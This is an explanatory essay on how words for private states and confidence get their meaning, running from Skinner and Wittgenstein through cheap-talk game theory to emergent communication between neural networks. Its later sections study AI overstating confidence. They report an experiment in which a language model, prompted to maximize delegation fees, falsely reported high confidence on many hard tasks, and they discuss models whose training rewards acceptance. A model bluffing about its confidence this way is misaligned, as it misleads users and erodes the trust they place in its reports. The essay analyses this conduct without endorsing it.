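Kondylidis and colleagues leave the study of people and language models to future work. A complete reversal like Ann and Ben's seems unlikely for ordinary English words, because a model learns them from the writing of millions of people who talk to each other in many different combinations. This is the three-agent remedy on a much larger scale. Users also know from the start that a doubtful answer needs checking, whereas Ann and Ben have to learn what response red requires.

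Two parties are more likely to mean different things by words of degree. In the earlier example, the model's "fairly sure" means a roughly even chance, and the regular user has learned to check. Suppose that the user's own "fairly sure" about a date is right 95 percent of the time, and that the model has learned to go ahead without checking. Each responds correctly when the other uses the phrase. Problems start when a colleague takes over the conversation, or when another model works from the transcript and treats every "fairly sure" alike.

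The experiment suggests testing this by giving the model's words to someone who has never worked with it and seeing whether that person still acts correctly. A second copy of the model can't stand in for the newcomer, because it would read the words as the original does. It could play the part of Ann reading her own notes, though. If the copy sees only "fairly sure" and has to decide whether to check, any gap between how the model writes and reads the phrase will lead to errors. But success would not show that people read the phrase the same way, since two networks can work well with text that humans misread.

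Adding more partners also can't expose a difference that never affects what anyone does. One model might write "unsure" when a topic was rare in its training text, and another might write it when two answers seem about equally good. Users should check the answer in both cases, and they do, so adding more users gives no one a reason to notice that the word goes with different states in the two models.

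*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) is more optimistic about reward. It argues that success at a task provides a public standard for agents' messages even if their internal representations are private, because others can observe that the messages are consistent and can decode them. Ann and Ben's messages are also consistent and decodable, but the reward only shows which acts are right. A third player was needed to give each word one meaning, and even a third player can't distinguish states that call for the same act.

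### How people learn words for pain

People manage to share words for states that only the speaker can feel. A parent can teach a child the word "toothache" without feeling the child's ache. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner (1945) tried to explain how in *The operational analysis of psychological terms*. He treated speech as behavior that a community shapes by rewarding it, for example with approval or help. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*, a set of excerpts from the paper, he points out that this kind of teaching normally requires the thing named to affect both the speaker and the community. A parent can reward a child for saying "dog" when they can both see a dog, but can't teach "toothache" in the same way.

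One solution is to rely on something public that accompanies the private event. A parent who sees a child take a hard knock can teach the child to say "that hurts." This teaching can be quite precise if the public and private events reliably occur together. For example, a teacher who sees which object a blind man is holding can teach him to name objects by touch.

According to Skinner, the community more often relies on other responses to the same private event, such as a hand on the jaw, a grimace or a groan. Children do most of these without being taught, so a parent can use them as evidence of pain before the child has any words for it.

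People can also extend words from public things to private ones that resemble them. They call needles and knives sharp, and then call some pains sharp. And they can keep using a word for their own behavior when the behavior becomes too slight for others to notice. Someone who learned to say "I'm counting" while counting aloud can later say it while counting silently.

All of these methods are imprecise. The child may hold its jaw for another reason, and a knock may not hurt. Skinner thought this was why words for private events have "never formed a stable and acceptable vocabulary" that people use uniformly. People learn to make a distinction when others respond differently depending on whether they get it right. If the community can't tell two inner states apart, it can't train anyone to do so, and Skinner concluded that speakers can't clearly know themselves either. By the same reasoning,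 a model whose training never rewarded it for distinguishing two of its internal states would have been under little pressure to learn separate words for them.

The weak point in Skinner's account is the private event. He infers the toothache from the groan and the hand on the jaw, then uses it to explain why the child says "toothache". But a child who had only learned to say the word whenever it held its jaw would look the same to its parents. Skinner insisted that his toothache was "just as physical as my typewriter", though not public. Even if he was right, a physical cause that nobody can observe separately from its effects does little to explain them.

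### The diary and the beetle

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein asked whether a person could name a sensation without any of this outward help. The words of such a private language would refer to sensations that only the speaker can know, so nobody else could understand them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* distinguishes this from a secret code, which someone else could in principle break. Wittgenstein argued that a private language is impossible because even its speaker could not give the words a meaning.

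In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary in which he writes "S" every day he has a certain sensation. He can't explain the sign to anyone, so he tries to give it a meaning by concentrating on the sensation as he writes. A week later, he writes "S" again. If it means whatever he is feeling now, he can't be wrong, but he hasn't made a claim about anything either. If it means the sensation he named last week, something has to settle which sensation that was. He has only his present impression to go by, so "whatever is going to seem right to me is right". He compares consulting his memory a second time to buying several copies of the morning paper to check that its report is true.

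Wittgenstein then gives the sign a use by supposing that whenever he writes "S", an instrument shows that his blood pressure has risen. He can now announce a rise without the instrument. The sign now has a meaning that anyone can learn, but it no longer matters whether he has the same sensation each time. He could identify it wrongly every time and still be right about his blood pressure.

In Wittgenstein's best-known example, everyone in a group has a box and calls what is in it a "beetle", and no one can look into anyone else's box. People might have different things in their boxes, and some boxes might be empty. If these people nevertheless have a use for the word "beetle", the contents of the boxes play no part in that use. Wittgenstein rejects the idea that "pain" works as a label for an object in a box, but he doesn't conclude that pain is nothing. In a remark quoted in *Hauptli's Lecture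 Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (2012), he suggests that saying "it hurts" replaces crying and doesn't describe it. On this view, a child who learns the words learns a new way to express pain.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which applies Wittgenstein's ideas to language models, likewise locates meaning in shared practices, not internal states. If that is right, we would not learn what "unsure" means by finding the activation that produces it. We could still use the activation to check whether the model uses the word reliably, just as Wittgenstein uses the instrument to check whether "S" is a good sign of rising blood pressure.

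The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the diary argument doesn't depend on memory being unreliable. Concentrating on a sensation while making a mark doesn't establish how to use the mark afterwards, so even a diarist with a perfect memory would have nothing definite to remember. Many critics have read the argument as an attack on memory, and they ask why anyone should trust their memory of what "red" means if a diarist can't trust his memory of a sensation.

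A harder case is someone who has lived alone on an island since birth. It seems possible for them to invent signs for plants and weather, although no community has ever corrected them. According to the encyclopedia, this is possible because the islander's world doesn't depend on their impressions, so they can get a sign wrong and find out. On this reading, a language must be one that other people could learn, but nobody else has to speak it. The philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 reading does require a community, because it is the community's judgment that a person has passed its test for using "plus" that makes it correct to say they mean addition by the word. According to the encyclopedia, Kripke relies on ideas that Wittgenstein rejected.

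The switch game offers a concrete case of a third party fixing a meaning, though it can't settle what Wittgenstein meant. Carl never judges whether Ann uses "ba" correctly. He is one more listener who has to respond correctly, and the correction comes from the reward. Ann could get the same correction without Carl from notes to herself, because she can lose a point by misreading them, whereas the diarist can't lose anything by misreading "S". So in this game other people are a convenient source of correction but not the only possible one, which fits the less demanding reading better.

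### What a model has instead of a groan

A parent who hears "it hurts" can look for a cause, watch how the child behaves, and draw on a lifetime in a similar body. For a model, causes are the easiest of these to check. Researchers can ask it questions with known answers, remove a file it needs, or change an activation directly, and then see whether its words change. They can also record its activations, much as the teacher can see what the blind man is touching. This helps with the weak point in Skinner's account, because researchers can measure the internal state separately from the words. But ordinary users see only the words, and even researchers have to decide which patterns in the activations to look for.

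Behavior is a weaker check on what a model means by a word than on what a child means. A baby cries before it can talk, so its cries are evidence that doesn't depend on learning the word "pain". A model learns to write "ouch" from the same human text that teaches it to write "it hurts". *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) notes that models' reports about themselves are hard to separate from imitation of such text. A user can also check whether a model that writes "unsure" looks the answer up or declines to give one. Looking the answer up is better evidence than writing "ouch", unless the developers trained the model to do so whenever it writes "unsure".

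The remaining checks assume a shared body. "Sharp pain" is informative because a needle does much the same to the listener's skin as to the speaker's. Wittgenstein wrote that we can say something has sensations only if it is a living human being or behaves like one. A model has no body, so it can't show pain by holding its jaw or limping. "Unsure" depends much less on a body. People show that they are unsure by checking, asking for help or refusing to bet, and a model can do all of these.

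The checks can also disagree. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers gave a model an artificial "pain" state that changed its behavior and that they could still detect in its activations, but the model hardly ever reported the state more often than in control conditions. If a child limps and says that nothing hurts, its parents will probably trust the limp, because they know from their own bodies what usually makes people limp. Nobody has comparable experience with a model, so it is much harder to know whether its changed behavior indicates pain the way a limp does.

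## How far can interests diverge before words stop carrying information?

The sexton and Revere want the same warning, and Ann and Ben earn the same points. Their codes can go wrong, but neither partner gains by misleading the other. A sender with different interests may gain that way, and a receiver who knows this will discount what the sender says. For example, if training has rewarded a model for answers that users accept, its "sure" may mean less than it seems to. In the standard model of such communication, words become vaguer as interests diverge and stop carrying information only when the conflict is fairly large.

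### A roofer who wants more work

That model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Crawford and Sobel. The sender sees a number and sends a message, and the receiver responds by choosing a number. The messages are cheap talk, which means they are free to send, they bind no one, and the receiver can't check them. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses the model as a benchmark for language models that give advice, on the grounds that such an adviser usually writes after seeing the case, and can't commit beforehand to a way of reporting that outsiders could verify.

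Suppose a roofer inspects a roof whose damage θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 (sound) to 1 (ruined). The owner can't see the damage herself, but she has to decide what share *a* of the roof to repair. She wants the repairs to match the damage, so her loss is (*a* − θ)². The roofer wants somewhat more work than the roof needs, so his loss is (*a* − θ − *b*)², where *b* is his bias.

Exact reports can't last. Let *b* be 0.1, and suppose the owner believes whatever figure she hears. A roofer who sees damage of 0.5 will report 0.6. If she learns to subtract 0.1, he will report 0.7, and so on.

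Vague reports can last. Suppose the roofer says "minor" when the damage is below some cut *t* and "major" when it is above. The owner does best to repair the average of what the damage could be, which is *t*/2 after "minor" and (1 + *t*)/2 after "major". A roofer who sees damage of exactly *t* has to be indifferent between the two words. If he preferred "major", he would also prefer it for damage slightly below *t*, and the cut would move. He wants repairs of *t* + *b*, so this amount must lie halfway between the owner's two responses:

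*t* + *b* = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2] = 1/4 + *t*/2

*t* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and the owner repairs 0.15 of the roof after "minor" and 0.65 after "major". A roofer who sees damage of 0.29 would like to repair 0.39. He would exaggerate slightly if he could, but "major" leads to 0.26 too much repair, while "minor" leads to 0.24 too little, so he says "minor".

As the bias grows, the cut moves down, reaching 0 at *b* = 0.25. At that bias or higher, the roofer would call every roof "major", so the owner ignores him and repairs half the roof. The only equilibrium left is one in which the roofer's word carries no information, which economists call babbling.

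With a smaller bias there is room for more words. The roofer has to be indifferent at every cut, and Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes, derives a rule for the cuts from this:

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4*b*

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest of three intervals has length *l*, the others have lengths *l* + 4*b* and *l* + 8*b*. The three lengths can add up to 1 only if 12*b* is less than 1, so three messages need a bias below 1/12, or about 0.083. At a bias of 0.1, at most two messages are possible. Dean (2017) shows in *Cheap Talk* that, in general, *p* messages are possible only if 1/*p* is greater than 2*b*(*p* − 1). The table gives the most informative code for several biases. *Truthful AI Advisors* lists the intervals for four of them, and the bits follow from the interval lengths.

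| Bias | Most messages possible | Lengths of the intervals, from low damage to high | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 for the lowest, each later one 0.04 longer, up to 0.263 | 2.55 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.170, 0.330, 0.490 | 1.53 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 1.01 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300, 0.700 | 0.88 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260, 0.740 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The words for low damage are more precise than the words for high damage. A roofer who reports almost no damage goes against his own interest, so the owner can almost fully believe him. If he reports heavy damage, she can't tell how much of it is real. Similarly, if a model's goal is for users to rely on it slightly too much, it could use "unsure" precisely, but "sure" would have to cover a wide range of confidence levels.

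The roofer's bias hurts him too. At *b* = 0.1, the owner's average loss is 0.083 under babbling and 0.031 with two words. The roofer's average loss is always 0.01 more than hers, so he also gains from being informative. If he could bind himself to report exact figures, his loss would drop to 0.01. He can't, because she knows that he would rather exaggerate once he has seen the roof.

Babbling is always an equilibrium too, even when better codes exist. Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to focus on the most informative equilibrium. Wolitzky describes a later argument for this by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, which rules out an equilibrium if a sender in the lowest state would want to prove his state if he could. A roofer who finds a sound roof would like 0.1 of it repaired. Under babbling the owner repairs 0.5, so he would want to prove that the roof is sound, because no repairs would be closer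 to what he wants. With two words she repairs only 0.15, which is closer still, so he would rather not prove it. In this version of the model, only the equilibrium with the most messages passes the test. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the proof that these equilibria exist, but the theorem was right and they supplied a correct proof.

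People behave roughly, but not exactly, as the model predicts. *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) reports laboratory experiments in which senders conveyed less as interests diverged, and average payoffs came very close to those of the most informative equilibrium. But senders consistently revealed more than they should have if they cared only about their payoffs. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reviews other experiments. In some, receivers trusted messages too much even though they knew the senders' incentives, and in others, receivers were too cautious.

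The limit of 0.25 also depends on having only one thing to talk about. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy one at most. The seller wants a sale whatever the goods are worth, so the buyer learns nothing from praise for either one alone. But the seller can still say which is better. The values to the buyer of each good and of buying nothing are uniform between 0 and 1. Without talk, the buyer buys half the time. If the buyer knows which good is better, the chance of a sale rises to 2/3, whichever good it is, so the seller has no reason to lie. Similarly, a model that always wanted its work accepted might still rank two drafts honestly. Wolitzky doubts that such codes are robust, because they need a seller who doesn't care at all which good the buyer picks. Even a slight preference for selling one of them could decide what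 the seller says.

### Measuring common interest

The roofer's bias is the same in every state. Other senders and receivers agree completely in one state and disagree in another, so a single number for bias doesn't describe them. In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) used a rougher measure that works for any payoffs. A game with three states and three acts has three pairs of acts to compare in each state, or nine comparisons in all. Their measure, *C*, is the share of these comparisons in which sender and receiver prefer the same act. In one of their examples, the players agree on one pair in the first state, all three in the second and none in the third, so *C* is 4/9. *C* is 1 when they rank the acts the same way in every state and 0 when their rankings are reversed in every state.

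They then generated 1,500 games at each level of *C*, with three equally likely states and payoffs drawn at random from 0 to 99. For each game, they searched by computer for equilibria in which the receiver's acts carry information about the state. This requires the sender's signals to be informative and the receiver to use them.

The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with common interest. At the lowest levels a small minority had one, though the true number may be somewhat higher, since the search can miss equilibria. Even with complete common interest, the share stayed below 100 percent. In about one in nine of those games, the same act is best in every state, so the receiver has nothing to learn.

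Common interest is a poorer guide to how much information the signals carry. The most informative equilibria that Godfrey-Smith and Martínez found at low levels of *C* still carried a good deal, while one game with a high *C* had an equilibrium that carried only 0.03 bits. Who needs the information also matters. A receiver can ignore the sender if one act suits the receiver in every state. When only the sender prefers the same act in every state, the receiver still wants to know more, and the two sometimes reach a compromise in which the signals carry some information.

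### Information between opponents

A few games with a *C* of zero also had informative equilibria, which is surprising, because anything the receiver learns there seems to help them choose acts that the sender dislikes. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed a simple example. The first number in each cell is the sender's payoff and the second is the receiver's:

| State | Act X | Act Y | Act Z |
|---|---|---|---|
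| 1 | 5, 5 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |

In every state, the sender's favorite act is the receiver's least favorite, and vice versa. In the informative equilibrium, the sender hangs one lantern in state 1, two in state 3, and one or two with equal probability in state 2. The receiver chooses X after one lantern, and after two chooses Y with probability 2/3 and Z with probability 1/3.

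In state 1, the receiver would get 6 from Z instead of 5 from X. But the sender also sometimes shows one lantern in state 2, where Z gives the receiver nothing. After one lantern, state 1 is twice as likely as state 2, so X gives the receiver 4.67 on average and Z only 4. The coin toss in state 2 therefore protects the sender from Z in state 1. The sender can't gain by changing signals either. In state 1, the sender gets 5 from showing one lantern and an average of 4 from showing two. In each of the other states, the sender gets an average of 2 from either signal.

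The receiver's acts carry 0.67 bits about the state at this equilibrium, out of the 1.58 bits that a perfect code would give. But the equilibrium is fragile, because after two lanterns all three acts have the same average payoff for the receiver, exactly 2. The receiver could therefore always choose X after two lanterns without doing any worse. They would then choose X after either signal, and their acts would carry no information about the state.

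Neither player gains anything from those 0.67 bits. The receiver earns 3.33 on average and the sender earns 3, which is what they would earn if the receiver ignored the lanterns and always chose X. So acts can follow states to some degree even when this benefits neither player.

The example also depends on *C* comparing only how the players rank the acts, not how strongly they prefer them. In state 1, both players like X almost as much as their favorite act. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez tried a stricter measure that also takes into account whether each act gives a player more or less than that player's average payoff in the state. They still found an informative equilibrium in a game that scored zero. Some of the examples are less fragile than this one, but Godfrey-Smith and Martínez do not claim that any exist in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Wolitzky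 notes that every equilibrium in such games gives the players the same payoffs as babbling.

### Withholding and deceiving

A sender can also profit from vagueness when the players agree about most things. Shea and colleagues, who include Godfrey-Smith, discuss such a game, which they take from Skyrms:

| State | Act X | Act Y | Act Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
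| 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

The states are equally likely, and the sender hangs one lantern in states 1 and 2 and two lanterns in state 3. After seeing one lantern, the receiver doesn't know whether X or Y would give them 10. Guessing would give them 5 on average, so they choose Z, which gives them a certain 8. The sender gets 10 every time. If the sender used a separate signal for each state, the receiver would choose X in state 1 and Y in state 2. The receiver's average payoff would rise from 8.67 to 10, but the sender's would fall from 10 to 4.67.

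The signals carry 0.92 bits, as much as those of the sexton and Revere when they were stuck using one signal for both land and sea. The sexton and Revere would both have welcomed a better code but couldn't find one. In this game the sender prefers the vague code, so more practice, more forgetting or an extra signal wouldn't help.

Skyrms calls this deception, partly because a single lantern hung in state 1 raises the probability of state 2, which is not the actual state, from 1/3 to 1/2. Shea and colleagues disagree, because any signal that covers two states raises the probability of the one that is not actual, even when the players have identical interests. On their definition, deception requires a message with false content that leads the receiver to act in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Here the single lantern has the functional content "state 1 or state 2", which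 is true whenever the sender hangs it, and Z suits both states reasonably well, so they call this strategic withholding of information.

The receiver gets 8 by listening to this sender. With no signals at all, the receiver would always choose Y and get 6.67 on average, so listening is better than ignoring the sender. The sender can still seem to have cheated the receiver when 8 is compared with the 10 that full information would bring.

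Shea and colleagues give an example of real deception in an animal mating game where signals are costly. Males want to mate, and females want to mate only with high-quality males. A quarter of the males are high-quality. All of them send the signal, but so do a third of the low-quality males, so only half of the signals come from high-quality males. Females accept half of the males who send it. The signal still has the functional content "high quality", because that is the only state in which both sides do better than they would without signals. It is therefore false when a low-quality male sends it. This is deception if the female accepts him and attempted deception if she refuses.

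One objection is that this female isn't fooled. If she knows the odds, she takes the signal to mean that the male is either genuine or a mimic, which is true. An online essay, *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, quotes the philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis as accepting that a predator's copy of its prey's mating signal doesn't mislead, and that failing to reveal the whole truth need not be deception. The essay resists the idea that a trick stops being deceptive once everyone has allowed for it. In another paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis call mimicry a prototypical example of deception and propose a new account of what signals mean, under which the receiver is misled.

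These authors have disagreed mostly about mimics. Fallis and Lewis's remark about the whole truth implies that they agree with Shea and colleagues, and not with Skyrms, about the sender who merges two states. A receiver who knows the code understands one lantern as "state 1 or state 2", so the report is vague but truthful.

The roofer's "major" is truthful in the same way, even for damage of 0.35, if the owner knows that he uses the word for anything above 0.3. A new customer may misread it and pay for repairs that the roof doesn't need, just as a newcomer may misread a model's "fairly sure". The theory assumes that the receiver always knows how the sender uses words, but the experiments with overly trusting receivers suggest that real receivers often don't know this.

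### Networks that bargain

All these results describe equilibria, and learners may never reach them. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether neural networks with partly conflicting interests would learn to communicate. Two networks had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each network had its own values for the items, from 0 to 10, and couldn't see the other's. They took turns proposing a division until one accepted the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. The number of turns varied at random between 4 and 10, because with a fixed limit the first network learned to wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

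The experimenters could open or close two channels. The first showed each network its partner's proposals, which were binding. The second was for cheap talk, strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start and didn't commit the sender to anything. When only the second channel was open, a network could accept a proposal without seeing it. Selfish networks learned from their own reward, and prosocial ones from the sum of both networks' rewards.

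Selfish networks made no use of the symbols. They achieved 75 percent of the best possible joint reward with the symbols alone and 77 percent with no communication. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, and they took turns at random claiming everything. Prosocial networks reached 99 percent with the symbols and 95 percent without communication. The gain is small because a prosocial pair can do well without communicating if one of them simply takes everything it values.

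The messages are stronger evidence. Cao and colleagues trained separate networks to guess the players' hidden values from the messages and the item pool. For prosocial pairs, the guesses about the second player's values were right 81 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guesses made without the messages or the pool. Guesses about the first player's values were right only 26 percent of the time, because the second player had become the speaker and the first the listener. For selfish pairs, the guesses were right 21 percent of the time for one player and 25 percent for the other.

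Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, caution that informative messages don't prove communication, since the receiver may ignore them. A drop in success when researchers remove the channel doesn't prove it either, because the channel's extra capacity may have helped the networks learn. In the prosocial pairs, however, the messages also helped predict the division the players finally accepted, with accuracy rising from 57 percent with the item pool alone to 80 percent with the messages. For selfish pairs, accuracy was 94 percent either way, because they asked for everything whatever the messages were.

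Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation seems necessary for language to emerge. They cited Crawford and Sobel for the view that no communication is to be expected once interests diverge by a finite amount, but the theorem allows some communication when the divergence is small enough. With the roofer's bias of 0.1, two words can still carry information. The selfish networks also had some interests in common, since both gain when each gets the items it values more. They bargained when they could see each other's binding proposals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first network ended up with 0.24 less than its opening demand and the second with 0.18 less. Cao and colleagues suspected that the symbols failed partly because the networks had no memory of earlier games and so couldn't punish a liar.

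In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) varied the conflict of interest between two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender sees a target on a circle, and the receiver picks a point on it. The sender wants that point to be on the target, while the receiver wants it to be a fixed angle away. This angle, called the bias, ranges from 0 to 180 degrees. Each player's loss is the distance in degrees between the receiver's choice and the point that player wants. Without communication, the choice is unrelated to the target, and each player loses 90 degrees on average.

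The two players' losses always add up to at least the bias, which limits how much talk can help them. If the bias is 60 degrees, each player loses only 30 when the receiver points halfway between their targets, so both have much to gain from talking. At 180 degrees, the losses add up to 180 wherever the receiver points, so any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other and no code can help both.

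Networks trained with standard methods learned to communicate in this game when their interests conflicted only in part. They transferred less information as the bias grew, and almost none from about 120 degrees upward. Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication from manipulation, in which signals influence the receiver but only the sender benefits. If the bias is 120 degrees and the receiver always picks the sender's target, the messages carry full information, so a measure of information alone would rate the communication as perfect. The sender loses nothing, but the receiver loses 120 degrees, which is more than the 90 it would lose by ignoring every message.

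They also went back to the negotiation game but couldn't reproduce the earlier results with the symbol channel. They found that the network with the stronger position did better when it hid its proposal. When they changed the rule for ending the game so that both sides could benefit from talking, selfish networks began to communicate. So the failure to communicate in 2018 was due at least as much to the rules of that game as to selfishness in general.

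In *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020), competition between teams led to better codes, but the sender and receiver within each team still shared a goal, so the result concerns a different kind of conflict. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, found that researchers had rarely studied fully competitive settings.

The networks in these experiments started with symbols that meant nothing, so a receiver lost little by learning to ignore a selfish sender. A language model starts with English words that people already believe. If its interests diverge from its users', its words may keep influencing users long after the words stop being informative.

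## Which incentives lead a model to report its confidence honestly?

The roofer's customer can't change his bias, but the developers of a language model can change its interests by choosing what its training rewards. A commercial model could easily end up with an interest in being used as often as possible, so that incentive is a good one to examine first.

### A fee for every task

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent with that interest. A user faces a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay an AI agent a fee to try it. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and it reports one or the other. It earns the fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails. She learns how good the agent is at a task only if she delegates it, because otherwise the agent never attempts it.

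Suppose a person can do a task herself or delegate it to an agent for a fee of 2. The finished task is worth 10 to her, and she counts her own effort as a loss of 6, so doing the task herself leaves her with 4. Delegating leaves her with 10 times the agent's chance of success, minus 2, so she should delegate only if that chance is above 0.6. The agent succeeds with probability 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.3 on hard ones, and 40 percent of tasks are easy.

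| The agent's reports | What the user does | Her average payoff | The agent's average fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | Delegates the easy tasks | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| Always "high", and she believes them | Delegates everything | 3.4 | 2 |
| Always "high", and she knows it | Does everything herself | 4 | 0 |

If the agent reports "high" on every task, its average chance of success is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. That is too low for her to delegate, so she stops and loses the 1.2 per task she would have gained from an honest agent. The agent also loses the 0.8 per task it would have earned by being honest. But on any single hard task, it earns 2 if she believes a report of "high" and nothing if it tells the truth. This conflict of interest is large enough to lead to the babbling that Crawford and Sobel described.

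A minority of honest agents can keep the word in use. Suppose some agents always report truthfully and she can't tell which. A "high" then comes either from an easy task or from a strategic agent bluffing about a hard one. Because 0.6 lies halfway between 0.3 and 0.9, she should delegate when she hears "high" as long as easy tasks outnumber bluffs, which they do if more than a third of agents are honest. Bluffing then works because the honest agents make "high" reliable enough for her to act on.

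### Why reputation doesn't keep the agent honest

Arghal and colleagues let the game run for two rounds to test whether users eventually catch a bluffing agent and stop hiring it. The user starts with beliefs about how likely the agent is to be honest and how likely it is to be able, meaning that it often finds tasks easy. She updates both beliefs after the first round.

Suppose she believes that all agents, including strategic ones, report truthfully. She then takes "high" to mean an easy task, and if the agent fails, she attributes it to the one-in-ten chance of bad luck and doesn't question its honesty. An agent with a hard task can therefore bluff, collect the fee and lose no trust when it fails, so honest reporting can't be an equilibrium. Arghal and colleagues prove this for both rounds, under mild conditions.

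If she expects bluffs, she does trust the agent less when it reports "high" and then fails. We use the numbers above and assume she knows that 40 percent of tasks are easy. An honest agent reports "high" and then fails on 4 percent of tasks, compared with 46 percent for a strategic agent that always bluffs.

| Her belief that the agent is honest | The same belief after one failed "high", if strategic agents always bluff | Share of hard tasks on which a patient strategic agent bluffs |
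|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 10% |
| 80% | 26% | 67% |
| 90% | 44% | 100% |

She delegates in the second round only if her belief is still at least a third. In the first two rows, if strategic agents bluffed on every hard task, one failure would push her belief below that. A bluff on a hard task fails with probability 0.7, so an agent that values today's fee at more than 0.7 of tomorrow's will still bluff every time. A more patient agent bluffs less often, but it can't stop completely, because then she would again put a failure down to bad luck and keep delegating, and bluffing would carry no penalty. It bluffs just often enough that one failure leaves her belief at exactly a third. In the last row, a failure doesn't push her belief below a third, so every strategic agent bluffs on every hard task.

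So the more the person delegating trusts agents, the more the strategic ones overstate their confidence. An agent that expects to fail can also underreport, hiding its weakness by persuading her not to delegate. But an agent reports low confidence on tasks it finds easy only if she takes "low" as the better sign, which requires her to believe that fewer than half of agents are honest.

Other models of reputation give mixed results. Arghal and colleagues cite 1985 work by Joel Sobel in which a sender may communicate more honestly over repeated dealings to build credibility. They also cite a model by Ely and Välimäki in which a mechanic's desire to look good can lead customers to stop hiring him.

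### A language model plays the agent

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In the prompt, they listed the payoffs, asked the model to maximize its fees over two rounds, and told it that it was a strategic agent whose report need not match the truth. They also gave it the true chance of success, either 0.85 or 0.15, so any false report had to come from the incentives rather than from misjudging the task. They varied the user's beliefs and the weight of the first fee, and collected 3,999 valid reports.

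The model reported high confidence on 98 percent of the easy tasks and 56 percent of the hard ones, which the prompt had just said it would probably fail. Theory predicts even more bluffing. Where bluffing on every hard task was the only equilibrium, the model bluffed 72 percent of the time. The payoffs it wrote down before each choice suggest that it would probably have bluffed more with a more accurate picture of the user. When she was certain to accept a "high", it put the chance at 68 percent on average, and it expected less than half of the next fee even when that fee was safe.

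The researchers also calculated that a user who took these reports at face value would lose 68 percent of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed would still suffer 71 percent of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. If every agent were strategic and fewer than 64 percent of them were able, a trusting user would be better off with no agent.

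In a second experiment, the model judged its own chances of answering correctly on 478 different mathematics questions, both with and without the game. The game raised its average stated confidence from 82 to 86 percent, while its accuracy fell from 73 to 67 percent for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Its confidence was 29 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones without the game, but only 14 points higher with it, so its confidence became a less reliable sign of which answers were right. More than half of its confidence reports in the game were exactly 100 percent.

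These results show what one model does when its instructions reward delegation, not that training has given any model this aim. A formula stood in for the user, and nobody played the second round. The loss calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff in that round, and about two thirds of the loss arises there. The share of hard tasks with a bluff also depended on the prompt's wording, ranging from 56 to 86 percent across five versions. The main results come from the version with the least bluffing.

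### Scoring the report against the outcome

The agent exaggerates because its fee depends on what it reports and not on what happens. A scoring rule changes this by comparing the stated confidence with the result. The best-known one is the Brier score, which charges a loss of (*q* − *a*)², where *q* is the stated probability of being right and *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true probability is *p*, the expected loss is

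*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

If a model is scored by the squared difference between its reported confidence *q* and the outcome (1 if it is right, 0 if it is wrong), its expected loss is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², where *p* is its chance of being right. The report affects only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. A model with a 0.3 chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.21 if it reports 0.3 and 0.57 if it reports 0.9. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if an honest report is the only one with the best expected score.

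Some rules that look just as sensible lack this property. If the loss were the plain distance between *q* and *a*, the same model would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.3 but only 0.30 by reporting 0, so it would do best to claim it was certainly wrong. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that the reward in a recent training method, which is based on this kind of distance with a smoothed measure of accuracy, isn't proper.

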